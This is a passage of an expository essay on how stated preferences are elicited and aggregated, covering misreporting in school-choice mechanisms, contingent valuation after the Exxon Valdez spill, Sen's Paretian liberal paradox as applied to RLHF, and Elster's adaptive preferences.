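The immediate harm was small, with between 3 and 10 applicants losing a scholarship because of these misreports. Applicants whom no programme was willing to admit were more than twice as likely to misreport. In a follow-up survey, respondents most often explained misreporting by citing slim chances of admission, and only three cited misunderstanding or mistrust of the system.

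Surveys alone are a poor guide to how often people misreport. Of 53 Israeli respondents who had demonstrably misreported, only 29 admitted it. In the United States, 17 per cent of surveyed medical students said the list they submitted to the national residency match was not their true order of preference. Only 5 per cent gave strategic reasons. The rest cited reasons such as family or location, or said they had made a mistake, and some of them may have been reporting what they wanted all things considered.

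Laboratory experiments avoid this ambiguity by using cash prizes, which everyone ranks the same way. In one experiment by Shengwu Li, students ranked four prizes and a computer handed them out in order of random priority scores. About 29 per cent of the lists did not rank the prizes by value. Hassidim and colleagues reanalysed the data and estimated that the same person was about three times as likely to misreport with the lowest score as with the highest. Because the scores were random, low expectations must have caused the difference.

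Low expectations could lead an applicant to misreport for two reasons. They may wrongly believe that modest requests are more likely to succeed. Or, as Dreyfuss, Heffetz and Rabin have argued, they may dislike disappointment enough to avoid asking for a place they will probably not get. In the second case the applicant has made no mistake, but the list is still not a ranking of the places, because it also reflects how the applicant feels about asking and being refused.

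Parents do not reliably manipulate their lists when it would help them. *Experimental School Choice with Parents* (2026) tested several mechanisms, including one that tries to give students places as high on their lists as possible overall. Under that mechanism, a parent can improve the chance of getting their first choice by falsely listing another popular school second or third, because giving the first-choice place to somebody else would then worsen the overall result more. Parents rarely did this, and did it no more often than under the other mechanisms. They seem to misreport according to rules of thumb more than actual incentives, so a strategy-proof mechanism removes the reason to misreport but may not stop parents from doing it.

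Many economists estimate what families value in a school by treating lists submitted under deferred acceptance as truthful. If applicants leave selective schools off their lists because they are unlikely to get in, economists will wrongly conclude that these applicants do not want to attend those schools.

### Obviously strategy-proof mechanisms

*Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Li, 2017) proposes a stricter requirement than strategy-proofness. A mechanism is *obviously* strategy-proof if, at the first point where honesty and any other strategy call for different actions, the worst result that honesty could still lead to is at least as good as the best result that the other strategy could lead to. A participant who sees this can choose honesty without working out what everyone else might do.

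The prize game meets this standard if players take turns choosing from the prizes that are left, but not if they submit lists in advance. With lists, an honest player might get their third-favourite prize, while a player who falsely ranks their second favourite first might get that prize. Honesty is still best, but to see why, a player has to consider case by case what the others might do. When players take turns, a player's best choice is plainly their favourite. According to *Designing Simple Mechanisms*, 93 per cent of games ended with the outcome honest play would produce when players took turns, compared with 64 per cent when they submitted lists.

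Taking turns works only when every school uses the same priority order. Itai Ashlagi and Yannai Gonczarowski proved that no obviously strategy-proof mechanism can, in general, reproduce the results of deferred acceptance. In the first example, student 3 can end up at C with an honest list, while a list with A first might get him A if the other two apply elsewhere. He can never gain by lying, but he has to reason through the cases to see it. A district that wants honesty to be obviously the best strategy may therefore have to give up school-specific priorities for siblings and neighbours.

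Li's standard does not guarantee that people will find the best strategy. A chess player who can force a win has an obviously dominant strategy and may still miss it. *Beyond Strategy-Proofness* describes experiments that included a version in which participants submitted rankings in turn and saw how many places were left. Justified envy fell, but did not disappear, when participants had information about both priorities and places. Correcting the overconfidence of lower-ranked participants often made them misreport more.

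### What parents know when they rank schools

An honest list may still depend on what the family knew. From 2002 the Charlotte-Mecklenburg district in North Carolina let parents name three schools. It gave them a guide of about 100 pages in which each school described its own strengths. Parents could look up test scores only on the district's website, one school at a time.

Hastings and Weinstein (2007), in *Information, School Choice, and Academic Achievement*, studied what happened when parents got the scores directly. In the summer of 2004, a federal law required the district to send a three-page list of scores to families at 16 underperforming schools and let them choose again. The share choosing a school other than their current one rose from 11 to 16 per cent, and these parents chose schools whose scores were about half a standard deviation higher than those of their spring choices.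 The families had also received official notice that their school had missed its targets, so the scores may not explain the whole change.

For the 2006–07 school year, Hastings and Weinstein ran a randomised experiment that removed this complication. At schools not covered by the law, some families received a one-page sheet listing the schools available to them, sorted by test score. The sheet raised the share of families choosing a school other than their guaranteed one from 31 per cent to about 38 per cent. At schools where families already received the three-page list, the simpler sheet made no detectable difference. Parents responded most when high-scoring schools were nearby.

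A single page therefore changed how a noticeable minority of parents ranked schools, which is a problem for the assumption that preferences are settled. One defence is that these parents had always wanted a good education for their children and had only now learned which schools offered it. Hastings, Van Weelden and Weinstein, in *Preferences, Information, and Parental Choice Behavior in Public School Choice*, estimated that simple information had the same effect as doubling the weight parents placed on academic performance. They compared choices within families and concluded that the sheets had made information easier to obtain, rather than merely suggesting that scores mattered.

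If they are right, these rankings are more stable than survey answers that people make up on the spot. But the settled preferences would then be about education, travel and safety, whereas the assignment mechanism collects rankings of schools. Those rankings combine a family's aims with its beliefs, and a strategy-proof rule cannot correct the beliefs. The sheets covered academic results, with odds of admission on some versions, but left out suspension rates and racial composition, which the district also published. Different facts might have led families to submit different but equally honest lists.

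Changes in a list can also be hard to interpret. In Mexico City, researchers gave students from poorer neighbourhoods a mock version of the exam that determines priority for high school places. Students who had underestimated themselves and then learned their scores listed an 18 per cent larger share of academic programmes. The researchers thought that learning about their own ability had changed what these students wanted. Hassidim and colleagues suggest that some had already wanted academic places but had left them out because they expected to be turned down.

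## Valuing the Exxon Valdez oil spill by survey

Governments sometimes need to know what something is worth to people who will never buy it, use it or see it. On 24 March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran onto a reef in Prince William Sound, Alaska, and spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil. Fishing crews and hotel owners could work out their losses from catches, prices and bookings. But people who never meant to visit the Sound also cared about the damage. Economists call the value people place on something they do not use its passive use value. It does not show in people's behaviour, so economists cannot estimate it from revealed preferences.

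Contingent valuation estimates such values by survey. Interviewers describe a change, such as a programme to prevent oil spills, and how people would pay for it, then ask whether they would. Researchers use the answers to estimate people's willingness to pay, meaning the most they would give up to get the change. They then multiply a typical amount by the number of households to get a value for the whole public.

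### The Alaska survey

The State of Alaska commissioned such a study for its expected lawsuit against Exxon. Carson, Mitchell and colleagues spent 18 months developing the questionnaire through focus groups, trial interviews and four pilot surveys (*Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use*, 2003).

Interviewers spent nearly half of the 40-minute final interview giving respondents information. They used maps and photographs to explain that the oil had killed between 75,000 and 150,000 birds, that no Alaskan bird species faced extinction, and that scientists expected the populations to recover within three to five years. They then described a ten-year plan in which two Coast Guard ships would escort every tanker through the Sound and prevent another such spill. Oil companies would pay part of the cost through a special tax, and each household would pay a one-off federal tax. After listing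 some reasons for voting against the plan, the interviewers asked whether the respondent would vote for it at a stated price.

An open question such as "What is the most you would pay?" lets a keen environmentalist name a huge sum without having to pay it. A yes-or-no question about paying a fixed price resembles a majority vote between two options, where nobody gains by lying. The comparison holds only if people think the government may act on their answers and could make them pay.

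The team interviewed 1,043 people across the United States, with a response rate of 75 per cent, and randomly assigned each household one of four prices. Support fell from 67 per cent at $10 to 52 per cent at $30, 51 per cent at $60 and 34 per cent at $120. A fall like this is the most basic sign that respondents are taking the price into account. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026) put questions of this kind to language models and found no such fall in Claude Haiku 4.5, which voted yes in all 600 first-round trials, even at $3,000 a year.

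Each person then heard a second price, higher if they had said yes and lower if they had said no. The two answers placed their willingness to pay within a range. The table gives the estimated share of households in each range and how much each group adds to the average willingness to pay, assuming every household would pay only the lowest amount in its range.

| Willingness to pay | Share of households | Added to the average |
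|---|---|---|
| $0 to $5 | 28.6% | $0 |
| $5 to $10 | 2.9% | $0.15 |
| $10 to $30 | 15.0% | $1.50 |
| $30 to $60 | 15.7% | $4.71 |
| $60 to $120 | 15.7% | $9.42 |
| $120 to $250 | 13.2% | $15.84 |
| Over $250 | 8.8% | $22.00 |

Average willingness to pay is about $54, and about two-fifths of that comes from the 9 per cent of households that would pay more than $250. The team instead used the median, the price at which half of all households would vote for the plan, which they estimated at $30. Multiplying the median by about 91 million English-speaking households gave $2.8 billion. The $54 average would have given $4.9 billion, and an average taken from a fitted curve would have given $7.2 billion.

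Choosing between the median and the average means choosing an aggregation rule. The median shows what a majority would accept. The average adds up money values, as the Clarke tax does, so it gives more weight to people with more money, and respondents with higher incomes did offer more. Carson and colleagues preferred the median because it was lower and depended less on statistical assumptions. They were cautious in other ways too, showing no photographs of oiled birds and counting "not sure" as a no.

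The figure mattered because a federal appeals court had held in *Ohio v. Department of the Interior* (1989) that public authorities could claim compensation for lost passive use. The court also struck down a ranking of methods that put contingent valuation last. Another group of economists later estimated the losses from cancelled recreation in the Sound at only $4 million, so almost the whole public claim depended on passive-use losses among people who did not visit. Exxon settled with the state and federal governments for $1 billion, on top of the more than $2 billion it spent on response and restoration. The case never went to trial, and no court ruled on the survey.

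### Do people overstate what they would pay?

Exxon hired its own economists, who concluded that the method was unreliable. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the federal agency that had to write rules for oil-spill claims, then asked a panel chaired by Arrow and Robert Solow to judge whether the method was reliable.

Arrow, Solow and colleagues (1993), in *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation*, found it plausible that surveys overstate values. In Norway, Seip and Strand had asked people what they would pay to join an environmental organisation. Some of them were later given the chance to join, and they paid significantly less than they had said they would. Duffield and Patterson asked one group in Montana whether they would donate to keep water flowing in two rivers where rare fish spawn, and asked another group for the money. People were more likely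 to say they would donate than to donate when asked, but those who donated gave about as much as the others had promised. A later review of laboratory experiments found that the median ratio of hypothetical to actual payments was 1.35.

Carson (2012), in *Contingent Valuation*, replies that these comparisons are weak evidence about a well-designed survey. Someone who wants the rivers protected has good reason to promise a donation so that a fundraising campaign starts, and then to let others pay. In the laboratory, experimenters often tell subjects that their answers will affect nothing. Neither problem arises when respondents believe that their answers may lead to a compulsory tax. The panel doubted that people believe this, and assumed that respondents know the referendum is hypothetical.

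Carson's best evidence comes from surveys that closely copied the wording of real ballot propositions and predicted the votes well. He and his colleagues also collected 616 comparisons between survey values and values inferred from behaviour, such as how far people travel to fish. The ratio of survey value to inferred value averaged 0.89. But this second check works only for things people use, because pure passive use involves no behaviour to compare. The size of any overstatement in the Alaska survey remains unknown.

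### Paying to keep something and being paid to lose it

The public already had a clean Sound before the spill, so in principle the right measure of the damage is willingness to accept, the smallest compensation people would accept for it. Carson and colleagues asked about willingness to pay instead, because respondents do not think they have a personal right to sell the Sound and find questions about selling it implausible.

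Willingness to accept is often much higher than willingness to pay. Suppose households would pay $30 each to save a wetland but would want $100 each to give it up, and a developer expects to make $50 per household by building on it. If the developer owns the wetland, he will build, because the households would pay less than he expects to make. If the households own it, they will keep it, because he would not pay what they want. The decision depends on who owned the wetland at the start, even though everybody's preferences are the same in both cases. This violates the assumption that preferences are enough to determine the decision.

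Economists and psychologists explain the gap differently. Michael Hanemann showed in 1991 that standard theory allows a large gap for public goods with no close substitutes. Income limits what a person can pay, but if money can't buy anything like the wetland, even a large sum may not make up for losing it. According to prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, people judge changes as gains or losses from their current situation and give losses more weight. Hanemann's explanation leaves preference orderings intact, but under prospect theory, which of two situations a person prefers can depend on which one they are already in.

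Carson cites a review by Horowitz and McConnell, who found similar gaps in surveys and in market experiments. He concludes, correctly, that surveys do not cause the gap, but the finding also means that switching from surveys to observed behaviour would not close it. Analysts who weigh a project's costs against its benefits would still have to choose between two very different numbers.

### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

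In the 1980s Kahneman found that people would pay only slightly more to clean up all the lakes in Ontario than to clean up the lakes in one region. *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992) tested for this insensitivity to scope. Exxon funded the study, though one of the researchers later wrote that the company had not influenced the design. They asked shoppers in malls what they would pay for a measure to stop migratory waterfowl from dying in oil-filled ponds. One group read that the measure would save 2,000 birds, another 20,000 and another 200,000. On average, people offered as much for 2,000 birds as for 200,000.

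People normally value each extra bird somewhat less than the last. But the average offer for the first 2,000 birds was substantial, and the next 198,000 added nothing to it. Critics suggested that respondents were paying for a "warm glow", the satisfaction of supporting a good cause, which is much the same however many birds are saved.

Carson blames the questionnaire, which also described the deaths as "much less than 1%" of the population for the smallest number, "less than 1%" for the middle one and "about 2%" for the largest. He thinks many professional ecologists would also have seen little difference between these losses. When Hanemann repeated the study in a mall with losses of 1% and 10%, people offered considerably more to prevent the larger one. Carson also lists 30 other comparisons in which people valued the larger good more highly. In two of the most careful, on DDT deposits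 off Los Angeles and a conservation zone in Australia, they were willing to pay nearly twice as much for the larger good.

So people can respond to scope, but these results do not establish that they respond enough. Diamond and Hausman (1994), in *Contingent Valuation: Is Some Number Better than No Number?*, pressed for a stricter check called the adding-up test. Suppose a household would pay at most $50 to protect two bays, and at most $30 to protect the first one alone. Once it has paid $30 and the first bay is safe, it should pay exactly $20 for the second. If it would pay $25, it would have paid $55 for both. Writing W for willingness to pay,

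W(A) + W(B, once A is safe and paid for) = W(A and B).

The equation holds no matter how quickly the value of each additional bay falls, so diminishing value cannot explain why a survey fails the test. Diamond and Hausman knew of no survey that had passed it.

In *Contingent Valuation: From Dubious to Hopeless* (2012), Hausman described a hypothetical survey of three groups. One would say how much they would pay to protect Prince William Sound. Another would be told that it was already safe and asked about an invented Prince Andrew Sound. The third would be asked about both. Hausman predicted that all three groups would offer similar amounts, so the first two amounts would add up to far more than the third. He concluded that respondents often have no stable preferences and make up their answers on the spot, and that such surveys should carry no weight in public decisions. He also complained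 that whenever a study fails a test, defenders call it badly designed and move on to the next study.

Carson objects that the adding-up test requires people to imagine that they have already received one good and paid for it. He adds that students failed a version of the test with coffee and pizza, which they bought all the time. This defends surveys but weakens the theory behind them. If preferences over pizza and coffee do not add up, the problem is partly the assumption of ordered preferences, not only the use of questions about distant bays.

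### What the panel recommended

The Arrow–Solow panel reported in January 1993, before much of this evidence existed. It concluded that good surveys could give estimates "reliable enough to be the starting point" for a court assessing damages, though not a figure the court should simply accept. For a survey to qualify, the panel said, researchers should draw a random sample, preferably interview people face to face, and ask how they would vote on a tax instead of how much they would pay. They should remind people of similar places that remain unharmed and of other uses for their money, allow them not to answer, and ask why they voted as they did. Where two designs seem equally good, researchers should choose the one likely to give the lower value.

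The Alaska team had already done most of this. But the panel thought the team had not sufficiently checked whether respondents believed the Sound would recover as described. The panel also said it would judge a survey unreliable if the answers varied too little with the scale of the damage, and the team had not compared spills of different sizes.

Market researchers had similarly reported that surveys are better at predicting which of two new products people will prefer than at predicting how much they will buy. The panel therefore urged the government to value a few reference spills, so that later respondents could say whether preventing a new spill was worth more or less than preventing one of those.

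### The dispute over BP's studies

Oil companies and governments paid for much of the research on both sides, and did so again after BP's Deepwater Horizon well blew out in 2010. With BP's support, Desvousges, Mathews and Train ran an adding-up test on a package of water quality improvements. They used a question format that Carson and a co-author had recommended for getting honest answers, and the estimates failed the test.

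John Whitehead, an economist who had worked for Florida on its claim against BP, challenged the result. In *They doth protest too much, methinks* (Whitehead, 2024), he admitted that his first attempt contained an embarrassing statistical error. His corrected analysis still found no clear failure, because the value of the whole package was so uncertain that the sum of the parts fell within its margin of error. His *Review of Contingent Valuation of Environmental Goods* (2024) gives a key estimate from the BP-funded data as $434, with a range from $234 to $2,062. The BP-funded team said they had used the questionnaire from an earlier study, which had produced an estimate of $279, with a range from $245 to $328. Whitehead is right that data this imprecise cannot show that the method failed, but they cannot show that it passed either.

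Whitehead concedes more about how respondents react to high prices. In a 2017 book of BP-funded studies, Parsons and Myers found that at high prices, support for a programme hardly falls as the price rises further. Whitehead calls their study well done and found the same problem in a survey of his own, where he estimated a 36 per cent chance that a respondent was ignoring the price. Allowing for this halved his estimate of willingness to pay. Such insensitivity to price is a serious problem for any total based on averages, since a few very large amounts can make up much of the sum.

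BP settled in 2015, and according to Whitehead neither Florida's survey nor the federal government's was used in litigation. Officials mainly use the method to decide whether policies are worth their cost. The US Environmental Protection Agency relied on it to estimate the benefits of the Clean Water Act, and by 2012 researchers had applied it in more than 130 countries, to subjects including vaccines in Africa and a baseball stadium in Kentucky. The Congressional Research Service's *Natural Resources* notes that the damage rules under Superfund, the federal pollution clean-up law, explicitly recognise it. Many researchers have since moved to choice experiments, which still rely on stated preferences but ask people to pick between several packages with different features and prices.

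### If people form preferences while answering

Hausman's charge is a blunt version of many psychologists' claim that people often construct their preferences during questioning. On this view, respondents form a value for Prince William Sound from whatever the question brings to mind, rather than reporting one they already held. A different question can therefore produce a different preference, not merely a different report of the same one. This goes further than the complaint that hardship distorts what people want, because that complaint assumes they want something definite.

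The panel gave examples from ordinary opinion polls. More people will agree to "not allow" something than to "forbid" it. On most questions, nearly a quarter of people choose "don't know" if interviewers offer it, but give an opinion if it isn't offered. Psychologists have also found that people's choices can conflict with the prices they give. Someone might choose a cleaner river over a $40 tax cut, which implies that the river is worth more than $40 to them, yet say that a $25 cut would be just as good as the river.

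Carson replies that different kinds of question give people different incentives, so even someone with settled preferences might answer them differently. He can also point out that a research centre repeated the Alaska questionnaire nationally two years later and got almost identical estimates. But if questions create preferences, the same questions should create similar ones each time.

The answers were not arbitrary, however. People who doubted that the escort ships would work offered less, and people who expected a worse spill offered more. Respondents seem to have based their answers on real concerns about wildlife, waste and their own budgets, much like the concerns parents in Charlotte had about schooling. The weak step is turning those concerns into a dollar amount, because caring about seabirds does not settle whether saving them is worth $30 or $90.

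If that is right, the total that an aggregation rule produces partly reflects the questionnaire. Whoever writes the questionnaire can influence the result, much as the person who sets the order of votes can when majority preferences form a cycle. Strategy-proof mechanisms do not prevent this, because a person with no preference beforehand has nothing to misreport. The same worry applies to any comparison made on request, including an annotator's choice between two chatbot responses.

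One response is to keep only the judgements that stay the same however researchers ask for them. As the market researchers found, these are more likely to be rankings than dollar amounts. But a rule that uses only rankings is again subject to Arrow's theorem, which the dollar amounts were a way to avoid.

Another is to treat the survey more like a jury. Jurors are not supposed to arrive with a verdict, and the survey's result would likewise no longer be a sum of preferences that people already had. People accept a jury's verdict because of how the court chose the jurors and what evidence it let them hear. A survey would need the same kind of defence, and the panel's suggestion that both sides in a lawsuit approve the questionnaire in advance would help to provide it.

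Hausman would leave the decision to Congress, or to officials who estimate the cost of restoring the damaged habitat or creating an equivalent one. Carson answers that some damage cannot be undone, and that offsetting the loss of one habitat with another could, in an extreme case, allow restored prairie in Nebraska to compensate for losing every wetland in San Francisco Bay. Someone would have to decide how much prairie is enough, and they could not determine from ecology alone what the public would accept.

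## Sen's and Elster's arguments against taking preferences at face value

The economist Amartya Sen and the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster argued that people's rankings leave out things on which a fair decision depends. A ranking does not show whether a wish concerns the person's own life or a neighbour's, what moved the person to choose as they did, or whether they would want something better if they thought they could have it. These omissions would remain even if people had definite views and reported them honestly, though psychologists doubt that people have a definite view of what a distant oil spill is worth before someone asks them.

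### Two readers and one book

Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, started from the premise that some choices are nobody else's business. People should be free to have pink walls or sleep on their bellies, for example, even if most of the community objects. He required only that at least two people each have the final say over at least one pair of options, and showed that even this much liberty can conflict with a unanimous preference.

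Sen's example was D. H. Lawrence's novel *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, which had been the subject of an obscenity trial in London ten years earlier. The example has one copy of the book and two possible readers, Prude and Lewd.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | (c) nobody reads it | (a) Prude reads it | (b) Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | (a) Prude reads it | (b) Lewd reads it | (c) nobody reads it |

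Prude would most like nobody to read the book, but he would rather read it himself than have it corrupt Lewd further. Lewd's first choice is for Prude to have to read it, because the thought amuses him. His last choice is for nobody to read it, which he thinks would be a waste.

- Between (a) and (c), the only question is whether Prude reads the book, so the decision is his. He prefers (c).
- Between (b) and (c), the only question is whether Lewd reads it, so the decision is his. He prefers (b).
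- Between (a) and (b), both of them prefer (a).

Society must therefore put (a) above (b), (b) above (c), and (c) above (a). Option (a) makes Prude read a book he would rather not read, (c) stops Lewd from reading it when he wants to, and (b) leaves both less satisfied than (a) would.

Sen proved that no rule for choosing among options can give at least two people the final say over at least one pair of options each and also meet two of Arrow's conditions, unrestricted domain and the Pareto principle that unanimous preferences prevail. The two people's pairs overlap in the story, but they need not. Suppose one person decides between w and x and ranks z > w > x > y, while another decides between y and z and ranks x > y > z > w. The first person puts w above x, and the second puts y above z. Both prefer x to y and z to w, so the Pareto principle completes the cycle w > x > y > z > w.

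Sen's theorem does not need Arrow's independence and social ordering conditions, because it requires only that some option be acceptable. According to Mapping Ignorance, the philosopher Hun Chung later proved that the conflict can arise even among people who describe and understand the same events differently.

Sen thought the Pareto principle was the condition to question. In the introduction to their collection *Utilitarianism and beyond* (Sen and Williams, 1982), he and the philosopher Bernard Williams imagine a man who does not want to read a book, but wants even more strongly that a certain woman should not read it. The second wish concerns something she has a right to decide, and they see no reason why its greater strength should make it morally more important. The Pareto principle does not distinguish between such wishes. It treats Prude's and Lewd's agreement on (a) as decisive, although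 each of them prefers it largely because of how it affects the other.

### Treating rights as powers, and trading them

One reply is that Sen misdescribed rights. Isaac Levi, in an essay in the same collection, traces this reply to Peter Bernholz, Robert Nozick and Peter Gärdenfors. On their view, a right gives a person control over some feature of the world, not over how two options are ranked socially. Prude and Lewd each control whether they themselves read the book. Prude doesn't read it, Lewd does, and the result is (b), with no cycle.

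A case that Allan Gibbard published in 1974 provides a good argument for this view. Two neighbours each choose the colour of their own wall, and one wants the colours to match while the other wants them to differ. If each neighbour's right means that society must adopt their ranking whenever two outcomes differ only in the colour of that neighbour's wall, the rights form a cycle even without the Pareto principle. If each neighbour simply paints their own wall, one of them is disappointed, but no cycle arises.

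But both readers like (b) less than (a). Treating rights as powers removes the contradiction, but society still sometimes ends up with an outcome that everyone likes less than another. Levi calls people "rugged" libertarians if, when this happens, they would revise their standard of what is good for society rather than change the rights.

Another reply is that Prude and Lewd can make a deal. The economist Pedro Schwartz, writing for Econlib, supposes that Lewd owns the only copy of the book. Lewd can sell it to Prude for a considerable price before reading it, and Prude can lock it away, which leaves both better off. Schwartz accepts that Sen's cycles occur, but thinks that property and markets developed partly to stop them from turning into conflicts.

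The sale works by adding an option that neither man had ranked, in which nobody reads the book and Prude is poorer. If Prude can't afford Lewd's price, the original problem remains. A deal to bring about (a) is less reliable. Prude would promise to read the book and Lewd would promise not to, but Prude prefers (c) to (a), so once he has the book he has a reason to leave it unopened. Enforcing his promise would require somebody to check what he reads at home.

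Sen hoped that people would come to respect each other's privacy. If neither man minded what the other read, the paradox would not arise. That may be the best practical answer, but it makes liberty depend on tolerant neighbours. Republican political theorists think this is not enough, because they hold that people are free only if others lack the power to interfere with them. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican* argues that freedom in this sense faces a version of the same paradox.

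### Does the paradox apply to chatbots?

Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applies Sen's theorem to RLHF. He treats the people who compare a model's responses as voters and the responses as options, and concludes that no democratic method can respect the private ethical preferences of more than one of them. He argues that a model aligned with everyone is therefore impossible, and that developers should publish their voting rules and build models for particular groups of users. His example has three outputs: (1) political party X is fascist, (2) it is not fascist, and (3) its agenda is complicated. One person ranks them 3, 1, 2 and the other ranks them 2, 3, 1. These rankings do not produce a paradox. Both people prefer 3 to 1, and if the second person decides between 2 and 3, 2 comes first and nothing conflicts. Sen's cycle would need the second person to rank them 1, 2,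 3.

Sen's theorem does not depend on the example. Sen proved that no rule can avoid the conflict for every possible combination of preferences, but this leaves open how often real users' preferences produce it. Mishra therefore goes too far when he writes that any system built with RLHF will be misaligned with every user in some respect.

Sen's argument is also hard to apply when a single model gives everybody the same statement. In his example, a person decides whether their own wall is pink. A statement given to everybody is more like the colour of the town hall, and it is hard to name two such statements that one user alone should choose between.

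Giving each user a separate model creates the missing private sphere. An option now has to specify what each person's model does, and if users care only about their own model, they can all have what they want. Mishra mentions a student who does not want to encounter racist language in a classroom chatbot. That student's model can avoid it without making anyone else worse off. A single underlying model would work equally well if it followed each user's settings.

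The paradox returns if users also care about one another's models. Suppose Prude and Lewd each have their own chatbot, and the question is whose will write an explicit novel. If they rank the answers as they did before, the same cycle results. The conflict comes from the wish to control other people's choices, and separate models do not remove that wish. A developer could still let each user decide and accept that both might have preferred a different outcome. That drawback seems minor for erotic fiction, but letting each user decide is the wrong approach for instructions on making a weapon, because the risk falls on other people and no user had a right to decide the matter alone.

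Mishra's own remedy, a separate model for each group, helps less because members of a group may still disagree about the model they share. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that training on everyone's pooled comparisons already applies an implicit aggregation rule, and lists personalisation as one way to make that rule more explicit. Users' rankings do not determine which questions each user decides for themselves, so a personalised system needs a separate rule for this.

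### The boy who would have taken the smaller apple

In *Rational Fools*, Sen (1977) examined the reasons behind preferences rather than their content. He tells a story of two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy invites the second to choose, and the second takes the large one. The first complains that this was unfair. The second asks which apple he would have taken, and the first says the small one, of course. The second then asks why he is complaining, since that is the one he got.

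If the first boy would have taken the small apple because his friend's pleasure pleases him, he has lost nothing. His anger suggests that he would instead have taken it because he thought whoever chose first ought to leave the large one, even though that would have left him somewhat worse off. He would have made the same choice for either reason.

Sen distinguishes two motives, sympathy and commitment, from narrow self-interest. A person acts from sympathy when other people's fortunes affect how well off that person feels, as when hearing about torture makes you sick. If it doesn't make you feel any worse off, but you think it is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it, that is commitment. Peter and Schmid (2005), in *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment*, note that economists can model sympathy easily enough by letting one person's welfare depend on another's. Commitment is harder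 to model because it breaks the link between what people choose and what is good for them.

Acting from commitment does not always leave people worse off. Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, argues that commitment differs from sympathy in the reason for the choice, not in the welfare the person expects from it. Someone who helps a stranger out of duty may be pleased afterwards. This makes the motive still harder to infer, since even a full record of people's choices and how they felt about them would not reveal it.

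Three people might each be willing to pay $30 for the tanker escorts in Prince William Sound. One plans to go kayaking there, one is distressed by the thought of dead birds, and one thinks the country owes it to Alaska. Their rankings are identical. An economist who counts the full $90 as the plan's benefit is right about the first two people, but has treated the third person's sense of duty as a gain to that person. The same problem arises with the students in the Tokyo experiment who let a project fail and so spared their partner a loss. Their reports could reflect sympathy, commitment or a mistake.

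Sen thought economists expected too much of a single preference ordering, which was meant to represent a person's interests, summarise their idea of what should be done, and predict what they will choose. A person who had no use for these distinctions would, he wrote, be "close to being a social moron". John Harsanyi had already given each person two orderings, one personal and one ethical. *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) explains that Sen found this insufficient because it does not tell a person what to do when the two conflict. Sen proposed that people also rank their rankings. The user who keeps eating Doritos may think it would be better to prefer vegetables, and that judgement provides information beyond their choices.

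### Preference as an overall judgement

The philosopher Daniel Hausman (not Jerry Hausman, the critic of contingent valuation) agrees that commitment matters but denies that it undermines the theory of rational choice. According to Peter and Schmid, he thinks economists should define a preference as a ranking that takes everything into account, including commitments. On this definition, the boy prefers to take the small apple, whatever his reasons. Philip Pettit also thinks that rational choice theory can accommodate commitment if economists interpret desires more carefully. Hans Bernhard Schmid sides with Sen because he thinks people often act on a group's goals rather than their own.

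Hausman's definition works well for predicting and explaining what people do, but it is less useful for adding preferences up. Kreitner, in *Anti-preferences*, describes two gaps that an economist has to cross, from choices to preferences and from preferences to welfare. He imagines a diner who orders chicken fricassee, gets steak au poivre by mistake, and enjoys it more than any meal in years. She is happier even though she did not get what she preferred. Hausman's definition widens the second gap, because the more a person's ranking reflects duty, the less its satisfaction shows that the person has gained anything.

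If an aggregation rule is based on people's overall judgements instead of their welfare, it has to count Prude's judgement that Lewd should not read the book, whether that judgement comes from disgust, worry about Lewd or religious principle. Lewd might prefer (a) to (b) but think it is not his business to have that preference count, and his ranking of the options cannot record that view.

### The fox and the grapes

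Elster's contribution to *Utilitarianism and beyond* begins with the fable of the fox who cannot reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. Under a rule based only on the fox's ranking, keeping the grapes from him does him no harm. But he thinks they are sour because he can't have them, so his opinion is a poor justification for keeping them from him.

Elster calls these adaptive preferences. Wanting what one cannot have is painful, and people reduce the pain by wanting it less, without deciding to. The fox has a definite preference, unlike the survey respondent who makes up a value on the spot, but Elster objects to how the fox came to have it.

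Preferences can also change for better reasons. A farm labourer might prefer a low wage in the country to a higher one in a city factory, then prefer the city once he has moved there. He may have learned what city life is like, or he may just have got used to it. Elster's test is to imagine sending him back. If he has learned something, he should go on preferring the city, but if he has only adapted, he will soon prefer the country again. In that case his preference depends on where he already lives, so it can't help decide where he should live.

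Elster does not object to people deliberately training themselves to be content, as Stoics and Buddhists do. He thinks such training usually raises a person's opinion of what they have, whereas sour grapes lower their opinion of what they have missed. A disappointed suitor, for example, can dwell on the faults of the women who turned him down, or he can learn to appreciate the one who accepted him.

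Elster also offers a rough formal condition for autonomy. A preference is not autonomous if a person strictly prefers x to y when one set of options is available, but strictly prefers y to x when the set is different. Losing the grapes may lead the fox to stop caring about some differences between fruits, but if he liked raspberries better than strawberries before, he should not now like strawberries better. In another example, a free civilian would rather be a prisoner in a concentration camp than a guard, but once inside, he would rather be a guard than a prisoner or even a free man.

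Checking this condition requires the same person's rankings under two different sets of options, but a ballot records only one ranking under one set. Elster concludes that "ethics needs history". He admits that he can list ways wants go wrong but cannot say what makes a want autonomous.

Elster's main example against utilitarianism, the view that the best option is the one that most satisfies people's wants, is the Industrial Revolution. He supposes that it raised people's wants faster than it satisfied them. The utility totals below are invented to fit his conditions.

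| | Farming society | Early industry | More widely shared industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| With pre-industrial wants | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| With industrial wants | 3 | 7 | 9 |

In Elster's example, people in a farming society have 10 units of utility and would not change places with anyone. After industrialisation they have 7, would be miserable if they had to go back, and want the 9 they can now imagine. A utilitarian who uses only rankings cannot say whether industrialisation was a mistake, because the old rankings put the farming society first and the new ones put it last. A utilitarian who adds up utilities must say it was, since 10 is more than 7. Elster finds this conclusion unacceptable. He thinks a large gain in autonomy must sometimes outweigh a small loss of satisfaction, or else a government could solve social problems by handing out tranquillisers.

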